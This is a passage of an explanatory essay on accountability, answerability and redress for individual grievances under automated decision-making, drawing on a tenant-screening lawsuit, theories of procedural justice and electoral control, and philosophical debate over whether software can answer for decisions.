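# Accountability and redress for individual grievances under automated decision-making

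## What it means to have a grievance heard

Accountability for automated decisions concerns who must answer, and to whom, when a person believes that software has made a wrong decision about them. Public authorities, lenders and employers use software to check records, score risks and apply eligibility rules. An *automated decision* is a decision about a person in which software determines the outcome, using either rules written by people or a model learned from data. The *affected person* is the person whom the decision is about and who bears its effects.

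This subject concerns how an affected person can get a wrong decision corrected. It also concerns *social cohesion*, meaning the trust, willingness to cooperate and acceptance of common institutions that let people live together without force. If people accept decisions that go against them partly because somebody has to defend those decisions, then handing the decisions to software could harm a society beyond the effects of individual errors.

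### The case of Catherine Taylor

In 2016 the data scientist Cathy O'Neil published the story of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who applied for federal housing assistance. *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), by the legal scholar Aziz Huq, opens with her story, though the article ends by rejecting any general right to a human decision. In Huq's version, Taylor fails an automated background check, loses the assistance, and learns of the error only because one conscientious person looks into it.

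The court record differs on the central point, since it shows that nobody refused her. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas, in *Taylor v. Tenant Tracker Inc* (2011), Catherine Taylor and her husband met an official of the Benton Public Housing Authority on April 7, 2010, after waiting a year and a half. The official, Wanda Taylor (no relation), ordered a report from the data company Tenant Tracker. It listed two Florida convictions for aggravated child abuse under the name Chantel Taylor, and three Illinois entries, for theft, forgery and drug possession, under the name Catherine Taylor. Both women shared the applicant's date of birth. The official read the report in front of the couple and immediately doubted the Chantel entries. She then saw that the Illinois offender had "Troy" tattooed on her left ankle, checked the applicant's ankle, found no tattoo,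 and wrote "no tattoo" in the margin. She approved the family that day. The Taylors never received a voucher, but only because the applicant had found a job in the meantime and the family's income had risen above the limit.

The correction changes what the case shows. In the retold version, a person repairs the damage after the software has done it, whereas in the court's version an official reviews the report with the applicant in the room before deciding, and the wrong decision never happens. The case is good evidence that a data company can attach strangers' convictions to an applicant's file and that an attentive official can remove them, but it doesn't show how often officials do so. Other applicants have fared worse. Davone Jackson, whose case The New York Times reported in *How Automated Background Checks Freeze Out Renters* (2020), lost a chance at low-income housing in Tennessee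 after a report from the screening company RealPage.

A *grievance* is an affected person's claim that a particular decision wronged them, whether or not they have voiced it yet. A general objection to background checks is not a grievance in this sense. *Redress* is anything that remedies a grievance: a corrected decision, reasons, an apology, compensation, or a sanction on those responsible. A person can get one form of redress without another, as Taylor did. The decision was in her favor, and Tenant Tracker sent a clean report the next afternoon, once it had more identifying details, but she still wanted compensation for the first report.

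Taylor sued under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a US law that requires reporting companies to follow reasonable procedures to assure "maximum possible accuracy". The district court dismissed the suit because the women on the report had committed the crimes, so nothing showed it to be "technically inaccurate", and because Taylor had no evidence that the company's procedures were negligent. The technical standard had rather weak legal support. In an earlier case, a report had listed twelve possible eviction suits against a would-be tenant, only two of which were his. An appeals panel rejected the standard two to one, but the full appeals court then split five to five, which left the original ruling in place.

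Taylor claimed that the episode had caused her "severe humiliation", a phrase quoted by the Eighth Circuit, the region's federal appeals court. The court upheld the dismissal on a different ground, that a brief episode of frustration and unhappiness did not amount to actual damages, according to Justia's summary of *Taylor v. Tenant Tracker, Inc* (2013). The same court has since ruled for another reporting company, which had put a speeding ticket on the wrong twin's report after relying on an official court website that treated the brothers as one person. The law firm Foley & Lardner, in *Eighth Circuit Affirms That Consumer Reporting Agencies May Reasonably Rely on Official Court Records* (2026), describes that ruling as reinforcing a critical defence for the industry.

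Redress can also come too late to help. Tenant-screening companies have 30 days by law to reinvestigate a disputed entry, as The Markup explains in *What Can You Do If Your Tenant Background Report Is Wrong* (2020). By then the landlord may have let the home to someone else, in which case the corrected report helps only if there is another home to offer.

### Accountability as a relationship

It is tempting to say that Wanda Taylor was accountable and the software was not. Whether that is right depends on what accountability consists of. Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), treats it as a relationship between an actor, who may be a person or an organisation, and a forum, which may be a superior, a parliament, a court, an auditor or a journalist. The relationship works in steps:

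1. The actor, under some obligation to do so, informs the forum about its conduct and explains and justifies it.
2. The forum questions the actor, either about the information or about whether the conduct was legitimate.
3. The forum passes judgement.
4. The actor may face consequences.

Bovens insists on the last step because the possibility of consequences, whether or not they follow, separates being held to account from merely giving out information. He prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions" because ombudsmen in many countries cannot punish anyone but can still be very effective in securing redress. Publishing information does not meet the definition because no particular forum has to examine it. Consulting people beforehand does not meet it either, because accountability looks back at conduct.

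The applicant got a hearing at the meeting in Benton, but on Bovens's definition nobody held the authority to account. Wanda Taylor had not yet made a decision that she could be asked to defend. She asked Catherine Taylor whether she had a criminal history and whether she was a registered sex offender, so Catherine did most of the explaining. If the authority had then refused the application and Catherine had challenged the refusal, the authority would have been the actor and a hearing officer or a court the forum. Human Rights Watch, in *Limited Right to Redress*, describes such a procedure for public housing, a programme related to the voucher scheme. Applicants may dispute the accuracy and relevance of a criminal record, and most local authorities provide a hearing with most of the safeguards needed for fairness. In many places, officials are likely to reverse the refusal once they have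 considered evidence of, for example, rehabilitation.

Tenant Tracker, by contrast, went through every step. The company was the actor and the federal court was the forum. The company explained in a sworn statement that its search had returned "Chantel" as a variant or possible alias of "Catherine", and the report carried a warning to subscribers to confirm matches with further identifying details. The district court examined the explanation and passed judgement on it. Had Taylor proved negligence, the company would have owed her damages, and punitive damages if the violation was wilful. Accountability in Bovens's sense was therefore complete, but Taylor received nothing. Accountability and redress need separate terms, because evidence that a forum exists does not show that anyone gets redress from it.

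Two narrower terms follow from this. *Answerability* is a decision-maker's duty to give reasons to the affected person, take questions and face judgement on the answers. Bovens's forum can be a minister or an auditor whom the affected person never meets, so an agency might be thoroughly accountable but hardly answerable to the people it turns down. *Replaceability*, which belongs to the last step of the model, is the possibility of removing a decision-maker by election, dismissal or recall. In a parliamentary democracy, as Bovens describes it, voters delegate power to representatives, representatives to ministers, and ministers to civil servants, while accountability runs back up the same chain and may end in a minister's resignation. Catherine Taylor could not remove Tenant Tracker, because the housing authority had chosen the company in 2003 and only the authority could drop it.

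The model is difficult to apply in practice because outsiders often cannot tell who contributed what to an organisation's conduct, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. Two states' courts, a data company, a housing authority and a federal screening requirement all had a part in the report on Taylor. A forum can hold the whole organisation liable, blame whoever is at the top, treat every member as responsible, or work out each individual's share. Bovens finds individual accountability the fairest basis for judgement, but it requires the most work from the forum, which has to reconstruct who did what. Taylor sued the company as a whole, so she did not have to do that reconstruction, but she still had to show that the company's procedures were at fault.

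### How a grievance forms

All of this presupposes that the person knows something has gone wrong. *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1980) traces what has to happen before any forum hears a case. A person must first recognise an experience as an injury, which the article calls naming. For example, shipyard workers who had installed asbestos for years took breathing trouble for granted until they came to see it as a disease. The next stage is blaming, in which the person attributes the injury to someone's fault and believes that something could be done about it. The article holds that a grievance exists only once this has happened, so a complaint about the weather is not a grievance, because nobody is responsible for the weather. The last stage is claiming, in which the person takes the grievance to whoever is responsible and asks for a remedy. A dispute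 begins when that party rejects the claim in whole or in part, and delay can count as rejection.

Most potential disputes end before any institution hears of them. Felstiner and colleagues suggest that the critical stage may be naming, when a person recognizes that an experience has harmed them. They offer this as a framework for research, however, and admit that naming is hard to study.

Catherine Taylor got through the stages unusually easily. She was in the room when the official read the report, and she already knew about her namesake in Illinois because other companies had made the same mistake and she had twice sued over such reports. Suppose instead that the authority had fed the report into a program that rejected anyone with a listed conviction, and had posted her the result. Naming would still have been fairly easy, because she would have known about the refusal, but blaming would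 have been hard. Without the report she could not have seen the Florida convictions, and she might have attributed the refusal to her income or to a shortage of vouchers. The National Housing Law Project, an advocacy organisation, similarly told US regulators that when landlords do not disclose their screening criteria, applicants cannot detect errors or understand the reasoning.

Automation can prevent a person from naming a grievance when no refusal arrives. A job applicant whom a ranking program places 400th hears nothing and may not suspect an error, because applicants expect silence. Claiming seems less fragile than naming or blaming, at least in principle, since a person who knows of the error and who made it can usually find an address to write to.

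Human officials also leave people uninformed, and software may do better in one respect. Felstiner and colleagues note that a researcher could find house buyers with unfair loan contracts by inspecting the loan documents, without waiting for the buyers to notice. Similarly, if a system keeps a record of every case, an auditor could search the records for people with wrongly matched convictions and write to them, though institutions may not do this.

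The stages model is a limited guide to evidence. Fitzgerald and Dickins (1981), in *Disputing in Legal and Nonlegal Contexts*, objected that the stages are indistinct and that even a well-designed survey cannot record many of the injuries that people never perceive. A low number of complaints about an automated system could therefore mean that it makes few errors or that few people can see them. Felstiner and colleagues suspected that reforms which ease access to courts mostly help people who have already reached the dispute stage, and that inequality takes effect earlier. *Human review*, the reconsideration of an automated decision by a person after the affected person objects, has the same weakness because it does nothing for someone who never objects.

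### Kinds of automation

What an affected person can find out also depends on the software. Some systems apply written rules, such as the income limit under which the Taylors lost their voucher. An official can state that limit, a family can check its own earnings against it, and a program can apply it without machine learning. Other systems use machine learning, which Huq, borrowing a textbook definition, describes as algorithms that "improve their knowledge or performance with experience". These systems derive their rules from past cases, which is why Huq thinks they suit decisions that institutions make in large numbers and have plenty of historical data on, such as welfare, hiring and bail.

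This difference changes what an applicant can dispute. Tenant Tracker's report contained five entries, and a reader could cross out the false ones with a pen. *Tenant Screening* (Planetizen, 2025) relays the case of Mary Louis, a Massachusetts renter who lost a home over a low score from an algorithm run by SafeRent Solutions. The score had no identifying details, such as a tattoo, to check. She could dispute the facts that went into it, if she knew them, or argue that it was a poor guide to whether she would pay her rent, though that is much harder for one applicant to prove.

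Systems also differ in what they leave for a person to do. Under full automation, the software's output takes effect without human intervention. In other systems, an official has an *override*, the power to substitute their own decision for the software's. Wanda Taylor did not need an override because the decision was already hers and the report was only an input to it. By the definition above, then, Catherine Taylor never faced an automated decision.

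Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control*, uses the term "quasi-automation" for systems in which a human merely rubber-stamps an automated result. His examples are drivers of partly self-driving cars, who need some 30 to 40 seconds to regain adequate control; border police who act on computer-generated suspicions about air passengers, at borders where a guard has on average 12 seconds per traveller; and Facebook's content moderators, who get a few seconds per item. To tell quasi-automation from real human judgement, he would ask how much time the person has, how well qualified they are, what support they receive, and whether they can see all the relevant information. He would also ask whether they must adapt to the system more than it serves them, and whether they carry heavy liability for its failures. Above all, they should have the authority to change the result and should use it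 regularly.

Wanda Taylor passes the tests that can be applied from the court record, because she had the file, the applicant and the authority, and she acted on her doubts. The last test is harder to apply than it looks, because an official who almost never disagrees with the software may be approving its results without scrutiny or may be using software that is almost never wrong. The rate of disagreement alone cannot show which. Wagner's examples also illustrate more than they measure, and his claim that police rarely disregard a computer's suggestion rests partly on conversations with people who know the field.

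His point about redress does not depend on those numbers. A person who approves a decision obscures who is at fault, takes the blame for an outcome they barely influenced, and may put the decision outside legal safeguards that cover only full automation. (European data protection law, for example, refers to decisions based "solely" on automated processing.) For that reason, a decision counts as automated when software determines the outcome, even if a person signs it. Wagner adds that blaming an individual and paying damages is not enough, because the procedure that caused the harm stays in place. Repairing the rule or model behind many decisions is called *system-level correction*. Wanda Taylor corrected one file by hand, which did not help the next applicant with a common name.

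### Three claims

The worry about automated decisions, put in full, combines three claims:

1. Human decision-makers who must answer to the people they decide about, and whom somebody can remove, support social cohesion.
2. Automation takes such people away.
3. Nothing else can do their work.

The Taylor case makes the last two somewhat more plausible but does not test any of them. It concerns one family and one official, and it has no bearing on whether Benton residents trusted their housing authority more because Wanda Taylor worked there.

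Any of the three claims could be false on its own, and each needs different evidence. Testing whether answerable officials support cohesion requires comparing people or places that differ in how officials treat them. Whether automation removes answerability depends on the arrangement, since a program can replace an official, advise one, or leave one in place only to approve its decisions. The claim that nothing can substitute for answerable officials is the most demanding, because a single working substitute, such as an appeal body, a right to see the data or a routine audit, would refute it. If that claim is false, societies could automate a great deal and keep what they value, provided they built the substitute. If only the claim about cohesion is false, a person whom software wrongly turns away still has a grievance and is still owed redress, but the case for keeping a human in the decision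 would have to rest on what that person is owed.

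## Why answerable and replaceable officials might hold a society together

If answerable and removable officials do support social cohesion, a clerk's conduct or a minister's resignation must somehow affect how people treat common institutions and each other. Philosophers, psychologists and political scientists have proposed at least six explanations of how this happens. Evidence against one does not refute the others, because they depend on different things. Some require an official who listens and explains, while others require only that somebody can dismiss the official.

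### Being heard as a sign of standing

*Procedural justice* is the fairness of how an authority reaches a decision, as distinct from the fairness of the outcome. The psychologist John Thibaut and the lawyer Laurens Walker studied it in trial settings in the 1970s. They argued that people are self-interested and like a procedure that lets them put their side because they expect a better result from it. In *What is procedural justice*, Tom Tyler looked beyond the courtroom, reasoning that most people's contact with legal authorities involves no dispute.

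Tyler and Allan Lind offered a different explanation, the group-value model, in their 1988 book *The Social Psychology of Procedural Justice*. According to Sivasubramaniam and Heuer's *Decision Makers and Decision Recipients*, a person generally judges a procedure fair if she thinks that the authority is trustworthy, the procedure is neutral, and the authority respects her rights, because she takes such treatment as a sign that her group values her. Being refused a benefit then does not lower her standing, and she remains willing to obey the authority and cooperate with others. *Social Psychology of Procedural Justice*, a summary of the book on Lind's Duke University page, adds that judgements of fairness often affect people's reactions to authorities more than outcomes do.

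A rival explanation is that people welcome respect because it usually comes before a good result. Tyler and colleagues (1996) acknowledged in *Understanding Why the Justice of Group Procedures Matters* that researchers had documented many benefits of fair procedures without making clear why they occur. In one of two studies in *The Role of Resource and Relational Concerns for Procedural Justice*, Salvadorans assessed a procedure for seeking redress for a rights violation. Trust, neutrality and standing affected their judgements through both material concerns and concern for their place in the group, so the group-value account is probably incomplete.

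The account would be wrong if respectful treatment stopped mattering to people whenever they knew it could not change the decision. Such treatment would also do little for cohesion if it left people pleased with the interviewer but no readier to trust anyone else. Evidence from surveys and field trials is most needed on whether one such encounter makes people more cooperative in general.

### A common judge in place of revenge

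John Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) gives a reason for official judgement that does not depend on how anyone feels about the official. Locke imagines people living without government in a state of equality, where "all the Power and Jurisdiction is reciprocal". Anyone may therefore punish a wrong, which makes people "judges in their own case". A man unjust enough to injure his brother is unlikely to condemn himself for it, and the brother, angry and partial to himself, is likely to punish too harshly. The first man then has a grievance of his own, and nobody has the authority to end the dispute. Government supplies a settled law, an impartial judge, and the power to carry out the sentence.

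Locke's judge must be impartial and obeyed, but does not have to be kind or elected. A milder version of the argument applies to people refused a flat. They do not usually start a feud with the housing authority, but someone with nowhere to take a complaint may threaten the staff, lie on the next form or stop paying what they owe.

The argument also applies to the authorities themselves. Locke points out that an absolute monarch is only a man and judges his own case too, and an agency that hears complaints against itself is in a similar position. He also holds that when people can go to court but the courts openly pervert justice, the parties are back in a state of war, so on his account a forum that never provides redress does not keep the peace.

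Communities that settle disputes without a common judge weaken Locke's case for having one. Robert Ellickson's *Order without Law* (1991) describes how ranchers and their neighbours in Shasta County, California, dealt with damage by straying cattle through informal norms and seldom turned to the law. But those neighbours expected to deal with each other for years and could punish a bad neighbour with gossip. An applicant and a lender have no such relationship, so Locke's case is stronger among strangers, and most people deal with large institutions as strangers.

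### Removal without bloodshed

Karl Popper's essay *On the Theory of Democracy*, published in Der Spiegel in 1987, is about quarrels between rulers and the people they rule. Popper rejects the old question of who should rule and divides states into those where people can remove a government without bloodshed and those where they cannot. Opponents who can win the next election have less reason to take up arms, and a government that voters can remove has a "strong incentive" to keep people content.

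Popper was writing about governments, and he remarked in passing that bureaucrats "can be held accountable only with difficulty, if at all". A person wronged by a benefits office therefore has to rely on the long chain of delegation from voter to minister to civil servant that Bovens describes. Project Syndicate's *Democracy without democrats* raises another objection, that Popper's definition is no help when the people removed are the ones who believe in democracy. Their successors might then refuse to give up power peacefully.

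Political scientists have built formal models of the incentive Popper had in mind. Fearon (1999), in *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians*, defines A as accountable to B when A is obliged to act on B's behalf and B can punish or reward A for the result. In a *sanctioning* model, the fear of dismissal makes self-interested officials work. In a *selection* model, voters use elections to keep good officials and drop bad ones.

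An invented example shows how the two differ. An official serves one term and then faces a vote, and whoever wins serves a second and final term. Each term in office is worth 10 points to the official, and working carefully subtracts 4. Careful work produces good service 80% of the time and careless work 30% of the time. Voters can see whether the service is good but not how carefully the official worked.

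Suppose first that all officials are self-interested. None of them works carefully in the second term, because no vote follows it. In the first term, however, voters can make re-election depend on good service. Careful work then raises the chance of a second term from 30% to 80%. Since a second term is worth 10 points, that increase is worth 5, which is more than the 4 points an official gives up by working carefully, so the official does so.

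Voters' threat to remove a careless incumbent is rather fragile. The incumbent and the challenger would be equally careless in the final term, so on election day voters have nothing to gain or lose by carrying out the threat. If the challenger looks even slightly better, voters will choose the challenger whatever the incumbent did. An incumbent who foresees this has no reason to make an effort.

Now suppose that 40 officials in every 100 are conscientious and always work carefully, while the other 60 find careful work so burdensome (a burden of 6 points, say) that they never do it. After the first term, 32 of the conscientious officials and 18 of the others will have provided good service. An incumbent who provided good service therefore has a 64% chance of being conscientious, compared with 40% for an untried challenger and 16% for an incumbent who provided bad service. Voters thus have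 a reason to keep incumbents whose service was good and replace those whose service was bad, which raises the share of conscientious officials from 40% to 52% in the second term.

The two effects can also work against each other. If self-interested officials again lose only 4 points by working carefully, they imitate the conscientious ones in the first term. Service improves at once, but nobody can tell from good service who is conscientious, so service in the second term is no better than if officials were chosen at random.

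| Officials | Good service, first term | Good service, second term |
|---|---|---|
| All self-interested, no vote | 30% | 30% |
| All self-interested, with a vote | 80% | 30% |
| 40% conscientious, the rest never careful, no vote | 50% | 50% |
| 40% conscientious, the rest never careful, with a vote | 50% | 56% |
| 40% conscientious, the rest careful when it pays, with a vote | 80% | 50% |

Ferejohn (1986), in *Incumbent performance and electoral control*, gave the classic sanctioning model. It has no final term, so effort doesn't collapse at the end. Performance is the official's effort multiplied by circumstances that only the official sees, and voters re-elect anyone whose performance reaches a target. The official does just enough to reach it, and only when circumstances make the effort worthwhile. If voters set the target too high, the official gives up, and if they set it too low, they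 get little effort.

In a comment on *Incumbent performance and electoral control*, Gieczewski and Li (2023) showed that the best target for voters to set is generally not constant. Ferejohn had concluded that it was, because he overlooked that a high target in later terms makes office less valuable and so weakens effort in all earlier terms. In the case they solve fully, where a defeated official can never return, voters become more lenient over time and the chance of re-election rises from 50% towards about 68%. Repeated re-election therefore doesn't necessarily mean that voters have lost control of an official.

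Ferejohn's other main result matters more for a person with a grievance: if voters judge an official only by what they each receive, they can end up with nothing. Suppose that three voters each demand 5 units of service and the official needs two votes. The official serves two of them and ignores the third, who would do better to demand 4. If the third voter does so, one of the others is left out and lowers their own demand, and the bidding continues until nobody demands anything and the official does nothing. Voters can avoid this only by judging the official on how the public as a whole has fared, which a single wrongful refusal hardly changes. The threat of removal can therefore raise the general standard of decisions and may spare many people a grievance, but it does not give redress to a person who already has one.

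Popper and Ferejohn disagree about which party system gives voters the most control. Popper favours two large parties, because coalitions blur responsibility and a party that loses five or ten per cent of its vote may stay in government. In Ferejohn's model two parties are worse, because the loser is next in line for office and has less to fear from defeat. Popper is worried about whether voters can find someone to blame, whereas Ferejohn assumes that they can and considers how much dismissal would hurt. (Ferejohn's proof also relies on the faulty equation, so his result is less secure than the intuition behind it.)

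All of this assumes that voters respond to what officials do. In *Democracy for Realists*, Achen and Bartels (2016) argue that they mostly do not. Instead, people vote out of social identity and according to how they feel about the times, and they punish incumbents for droughts, floods and even shark attacks, as in New Jersey in 1916. In the example above, if luck affects the vote so much that careful work raises the chance of re-election by only 30 percentage points, the work brings the official a benefit of 3 points but takes 4 points of effort, so the official stops doing it. An electorate can still do better than its average member when individual mistakes cancel out, but a drought or a recession pushes many voters in the same direction.

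Theorists have not settled how much replacing officials achieves, even with attentive voters. Kartik, Lipnowski and Pei (2025), in *Replacement and Reputation*, study a model with conscientious and opportunistic politicians and find that good long-run outcomes are always attainable but not guaranteed. Where conditions favour incentives, sustained effort is possible, but so is some shirking that persists indefinitely. Under other conditions, voters never fully discipline the opportunists and have to rely on selection.

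### Where blame goes, and why people stay

Removing an official may also protect their institution. In *A Systems Analysis of Political Life* (1965), the political scientist David Easton distinguished *specific support*, which is satisfaction with what the present authorities do, from *diffuse support*, which is attachment to the political system itself. He likened diffuse support to a reservoir of goodwill that lets people tolerate decisions they dislike. When something goes wrong, people can blame the official who is then removed and continue to respect the institution.

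Replacing an official can preserve trust in the institution only if people can see whom to blame and think of the office as separate from its holder. Easton accepted that goodwill toward the political system can run out when successive authorities disappoint people. His theory predicts that trust in an institution will recover after the responsible official leaves, even if the policy stays the same. If trust falls just as far whether or not anyone resigns, the theory is wrong about the effect of resignations. Survey questions about "trust in government" often can't be used to test this, because respondents may have either the current ministers or the whole system in mind.

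In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people respond when an institution declines. They can leave, which he called exit, or complain, which he called voice. A person who thinks a complaint might work has a reason to stay and make it, and the complaint gives managers information that a silent departure does not. Most people cannot easily leave a state, but they can withdraw from parts of it, for example by paying for a private school, working for undeclared cash or no longer applying for help they are entitled to.

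Hirschman's best-known case shows how exit can weaken voice. Nigeria's railways performed badly even though lorries competed with them. The customers who cared most about service, and would have complained loudest, had moved their goods to the roads. The railways could draw on public money, so losing this business did not worry their managers. A complaints procedure might fail in the same way if the people best able to use it have already gone elsewhere. It would count against the theory if people left at the same rate whether or not they had a working way to complain.

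### Fitting the rule to the person

Some grievances never arise because an official sees that a rule would produce an absurd result and works around it. A caseworker might accept a late form from someone who was in hospital on the due date. Michael Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) is the standard account of such discretion among teachers, police officers and welfare workers. Lipsky argued that they effectively make policy through their daily decisions, because no rulebook can anticipate every situation. He also thought that discretion added to the legitimacy of the welfare state, since it let clients believe that their well-being depended on the worker in front of them.

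The workers Lipsky describes have discretion, but they also have too many cases and too little time. They ration their help by making people wait, sort clients by stereotype, and pick out the ones who are likely to succeed, a practice known as creaming. Discretion can therefore produce sensible exceptions only where workers have some slack. It supports cohesion only if other people regard the exceptions as fair, and an applicant who didn't get one may well call them favouritism. If officials with more discretion treated similar cases more unequally, and applicants knew it, that discretion would damage trust.

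### The contrary theory

A sceptic can accept most of these observations and still deny that answerable officials do people much good. *On Cooling the Mark Out* (1952), by the sociologist Erving Goffman, describes how, after confidence tricksters have taken a victim's money, one of them stays behind to console the victim, or "mark", and help him accept the loss so that he does not go to the police. Goffman thought that ordinary institutions also have to manage people they have disappointed. They may let the person vent, offer a lesser status or a second chance, or stall.

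A complaints office could give people a courteous hearing without correcting a single decision. Goffman's account and the group-value model both predict that people who get such a hearing will accept a refusal more calmly. To test one against the other, a researcher needs to know which complainants were right. If courtesy calms the wrongly refused as well as the rightly refused, and the wrong decisions stand, the institution is stable while its victims go without redress. Locke would expect this arrangement to break down eventually, but Goffman gives reasons to think it might last, particularly if, as Felstiner and colleagues suspected, most injured people never make a claim.

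The sceptic can also say that officials are good at avoiding blame. R. Kent Weaver, in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986), argued that voters react more strongly to losses than to gains, so politicians often care more about escaping blame than winning credit. They may pass an unpopular decision to somebody else or find a scapegoat. This is a problem for Easton's mechanism, because dismissing a junior official may protect the institution's reputation just as well as dismissing the person at fault, and might suit those in charge better because they keep their jobs.

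Discretion also tends to favour the articulate. People who write fluent letters and know which official to ring are more likely to get an exception, a second look or an apology, while people who are ill, frightened or unsure of the language get the rule as written. The satisfaction of the articulate could make a system look more responsive than most of its users find it, although this is an objection to unequal access more than to hearings themselves.

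Finally, many societies have lasted for centuries under officials who did not answer to the people they ruled. In Qing China (1644 to 1912), a county magistrate collected the taxes and judged the lawsuits. The emperor appointed him and barred him from serving in his home province, and local people could neither elect nor dismiss him. This example counts against any claim that a large state needs popular control of officials to survive. It is weaker evidence against the claim about cohesion, which concerns living together without force. The Qing state used a great deal of force, and tens of millions of people died in the Taiping rebellion of 1850 to 1864. The magistrate also had some accountability, because he answered to his superiors and people could appeal to them against his decisions.

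### Answerability without replaceability, and the reverse

The theories above require different kinds of official. The group-value model, Locke's common judge and Hirschman's voice all need someone who will hear a complaint, and Lipsky's caseworker has to know enough about the person to see that the rule does not fit. None of these theories requires that anyone can dismiss the official. Popper's theory and the election models require only that officials can be dismissed. Fearon's definition, for instance, requires that the principal can punish or reward the agent but, unlike Bovens's, does not require the agent to explain anything. Easton's mechanism also depends on officials leaving office, though a public explanation may help people work out who should go.

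A judge with life tenure is answerable without being replaceable. The judge hears both sides and publishes reasons, and an appeal court may overturn the ruling, but the losing party cannot vote the judge out. Conversely, an agency head can be replaceable without being answerable, as when a minister can dismiss them at any time but the agency refuses applicants with a one-line letter.

*The Politician and the Judge* (Maskin and Tirole, 2004) compares two kinds of official who differ only in whether voters can remove them. "Politicians" must face re-election and "judges" need not. Maskin and Tirole think most of their points about judges also apply to appointed bureaucrats whose jobs do not depend on their decisions, which would include many of the people who decide on benefits. Re-election disciplines officials and lets voters remove those who do not share the public's aims. But it also tempts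 officials to pander by choosing what is popular over what they know to be right. In the basic model, politicians always make the popular choice if they care enough about staying in office and voters will not learn before the election whether a decision was correct. The model therefore favours judges for highly technical decisions, and also where the risk that a majority will oppress a minority is large enough. When that risk is only moderate, elected officials may do better.

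Pandering to voters can help some complainants. Maskin and Tirole cite research showing that people file more employment-discrimination charges in US states whose judges face re-election, apparently because those judges are more likely to award generous damages. But employees are a large group of voters. A person with an unusual grievance against a popular programme has no such group behind them, and has more to gain from an official who must listen and give reasons than from the right to help vote that official out.

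## Arguments over whether automation removes answerability

Automation could leave a wronged person with no official who has to listen and give reasons. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether it does, partly because they have different losses in mind. Some argue that software cannot answer for a decision, however accurate it is. Others argue that when agencies automate, they lose the knowledge they would need to explain their decisions, but that they could avoid this. Some lawyers doubt that automation takes much answerability away, because they think human officials never gave applicants much of it.

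### Standing behind a decision

Tasioulas (2023), in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, takes a case that looks good for automation: software that replaces appeal judges and reaches the legally correct result at least as often as they do. The law professor Eugene Volokh thinks such software would be good enough. In *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), he proposes to test it by whether its written opinions persuade expert lawyers as well as human judges' opinions do. Tasioulas replies that people would lose something even if the software passed. His argument runs roughly as follows:

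1. The rule of law respects people as reasoning agents, because it lets them learn the rules in advance, plan around them and expect officials to apply them.
2. Officials show this respect fully only if the rules are their actual reasons for a decision and they take responsibility for it.
3. Software cannot take responsibility, because it cannot step back and consider whether to commit itself to the law.
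4. Replacing judges with software therefore removes part of that respect, even if every decision stays the same.

Part of the loss concerns explanation. Tasioulas holds that an adequate explanation must be available to the affected person and understandable without technical training. It must also justify the decision with the reasons that actually produced it. Accurate software can fail these conditions. One image classifier told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Lex Machina predicts the outcome of US patent suits from data such as the names of the judges and law firms. Its predictions may be useful, but the name of a litigant's law firm is not a legal reason to rule against them. The requirement that the reasons be the real ones matters more now that language models can write plausible reasons for almost any result. A person reading a refusal letter cannot tell whether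 its reasons led to the refusal or were added afterwards.

Programs that apply written rules can meet all these conditions. If software refuses a family for having an income above the limit, the limit is both the justification for the refusal and its cause. Tasioulas accepts that such systems may solve the problem of explanation, but thinks they would still lack answerability. A litigant who thinks the judge got the law wrong can still value that the judge considered it and took responsibility for the result. He adds a third value, reciprocity, meaning that judge and litigant reason about the same law and both have to answer to it.

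One objection is that someone is always answerable, because people design the software and decide where to use it. Tasioulas agrees, but says automation still removes one kind of responsibility. The designers answer for a general choice to everyone the system affects, as a group, whereas a judge answers to one person for one decision. An applicant who asks the designers why she was refused may learn how the system works but not why it refused her.

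This distinction seems right, but it identifies a drawback of automation rather than a reason to prohibit it. Tasioulas himself says that gains in consistency might outweigh the loss, and those gains could be large. He cites a study of US asylum cases in which one judge admitted 5% of applicants and another 88%, although the courts had assigned the cases at random. Applicants refused by the stricter judge had a human who could answer for the decision, but many of them would have won before another judge. The argument is also weaker outside the courts. A bank employee who reads a credit score off a screen and declines the loan takes very little responsibility for the decision, so replacing that employee with software removes little answerability.

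Critics say that Tasioulas compares real software with ideal judges, even though human reasoning is often obscure and judges may invent their reasons after the fact. Huq argues that machine-learning tools may be roughly as opaque as human minds, and that the criminal courts are also a black box to a bewildered defendant. But Strandburg (2019), in *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools*, and Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023), in *Fairness and Machine Learning*, argue that the opacity of human minds doesn't justify exempting software from giving reasons, because institutions demand reasons from officials partly because nobody can see into an official's mind.

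Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, adds that an institution can explain a decision without examining anyone's private thoughts, by stating what procedure it followed, what evidence it used, whether it treated like cases alike and who authorised the decision. This is a good answer to the claim that humans are just as opaque as automated systems, but it also helps defenders of automation, because a well-documented system could supply the same information.

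Juries are harder for Tasioulas to explain. In *Commentary on John Tasioulas*, Stern, an appeal judge in New South Wales, points out that society accepts jury verdicts even though jurors give no reasons and nobody can check whether they followed the judge's directions. Stern suggests that the problem with automated decisions may be less the lack of an explanation than the lack of any human and moral framework.

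### Someone who could be in your place

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* that because citizens of a democracy are equals, one person may judge another only if their roles could be reversed. They expect machines to outperform human experts eventually, so they do not defend human judgement on the grounds that it produces better results. A juror meets their condition because she knows that she could one day be the defendant. Software cannot be a defendant, so its judgement is not judgement by an equal. They conclude that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it also has robot defendants.

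The theory explains why people might accept a verdict without reasons from twelve strangers but not from a machine. However, many human decisions also fail its standard. A citizen who rules on asylum claims will never face deportation from that country, and a bank's senior lending officer is unlikely to need a high-interest loan. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson require only that the roles be reversible in some meaningful sense, but a sense loose enough to cover the asylum judge may also cover automated systems. The legislators who set an income limit, for example, could lose their jobs and apply for the benefit themselves. If it is enough that the people who make a rule could become subject to it, software may apply the rule without violating equality. The objection to software would then have to be that equality matters in applying a rule as well as in writing it. That is plausible for a criminal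 conviction, where the verdict also condemns the defendant, but less so for an income test.

### Agencies that no longer know how they decide

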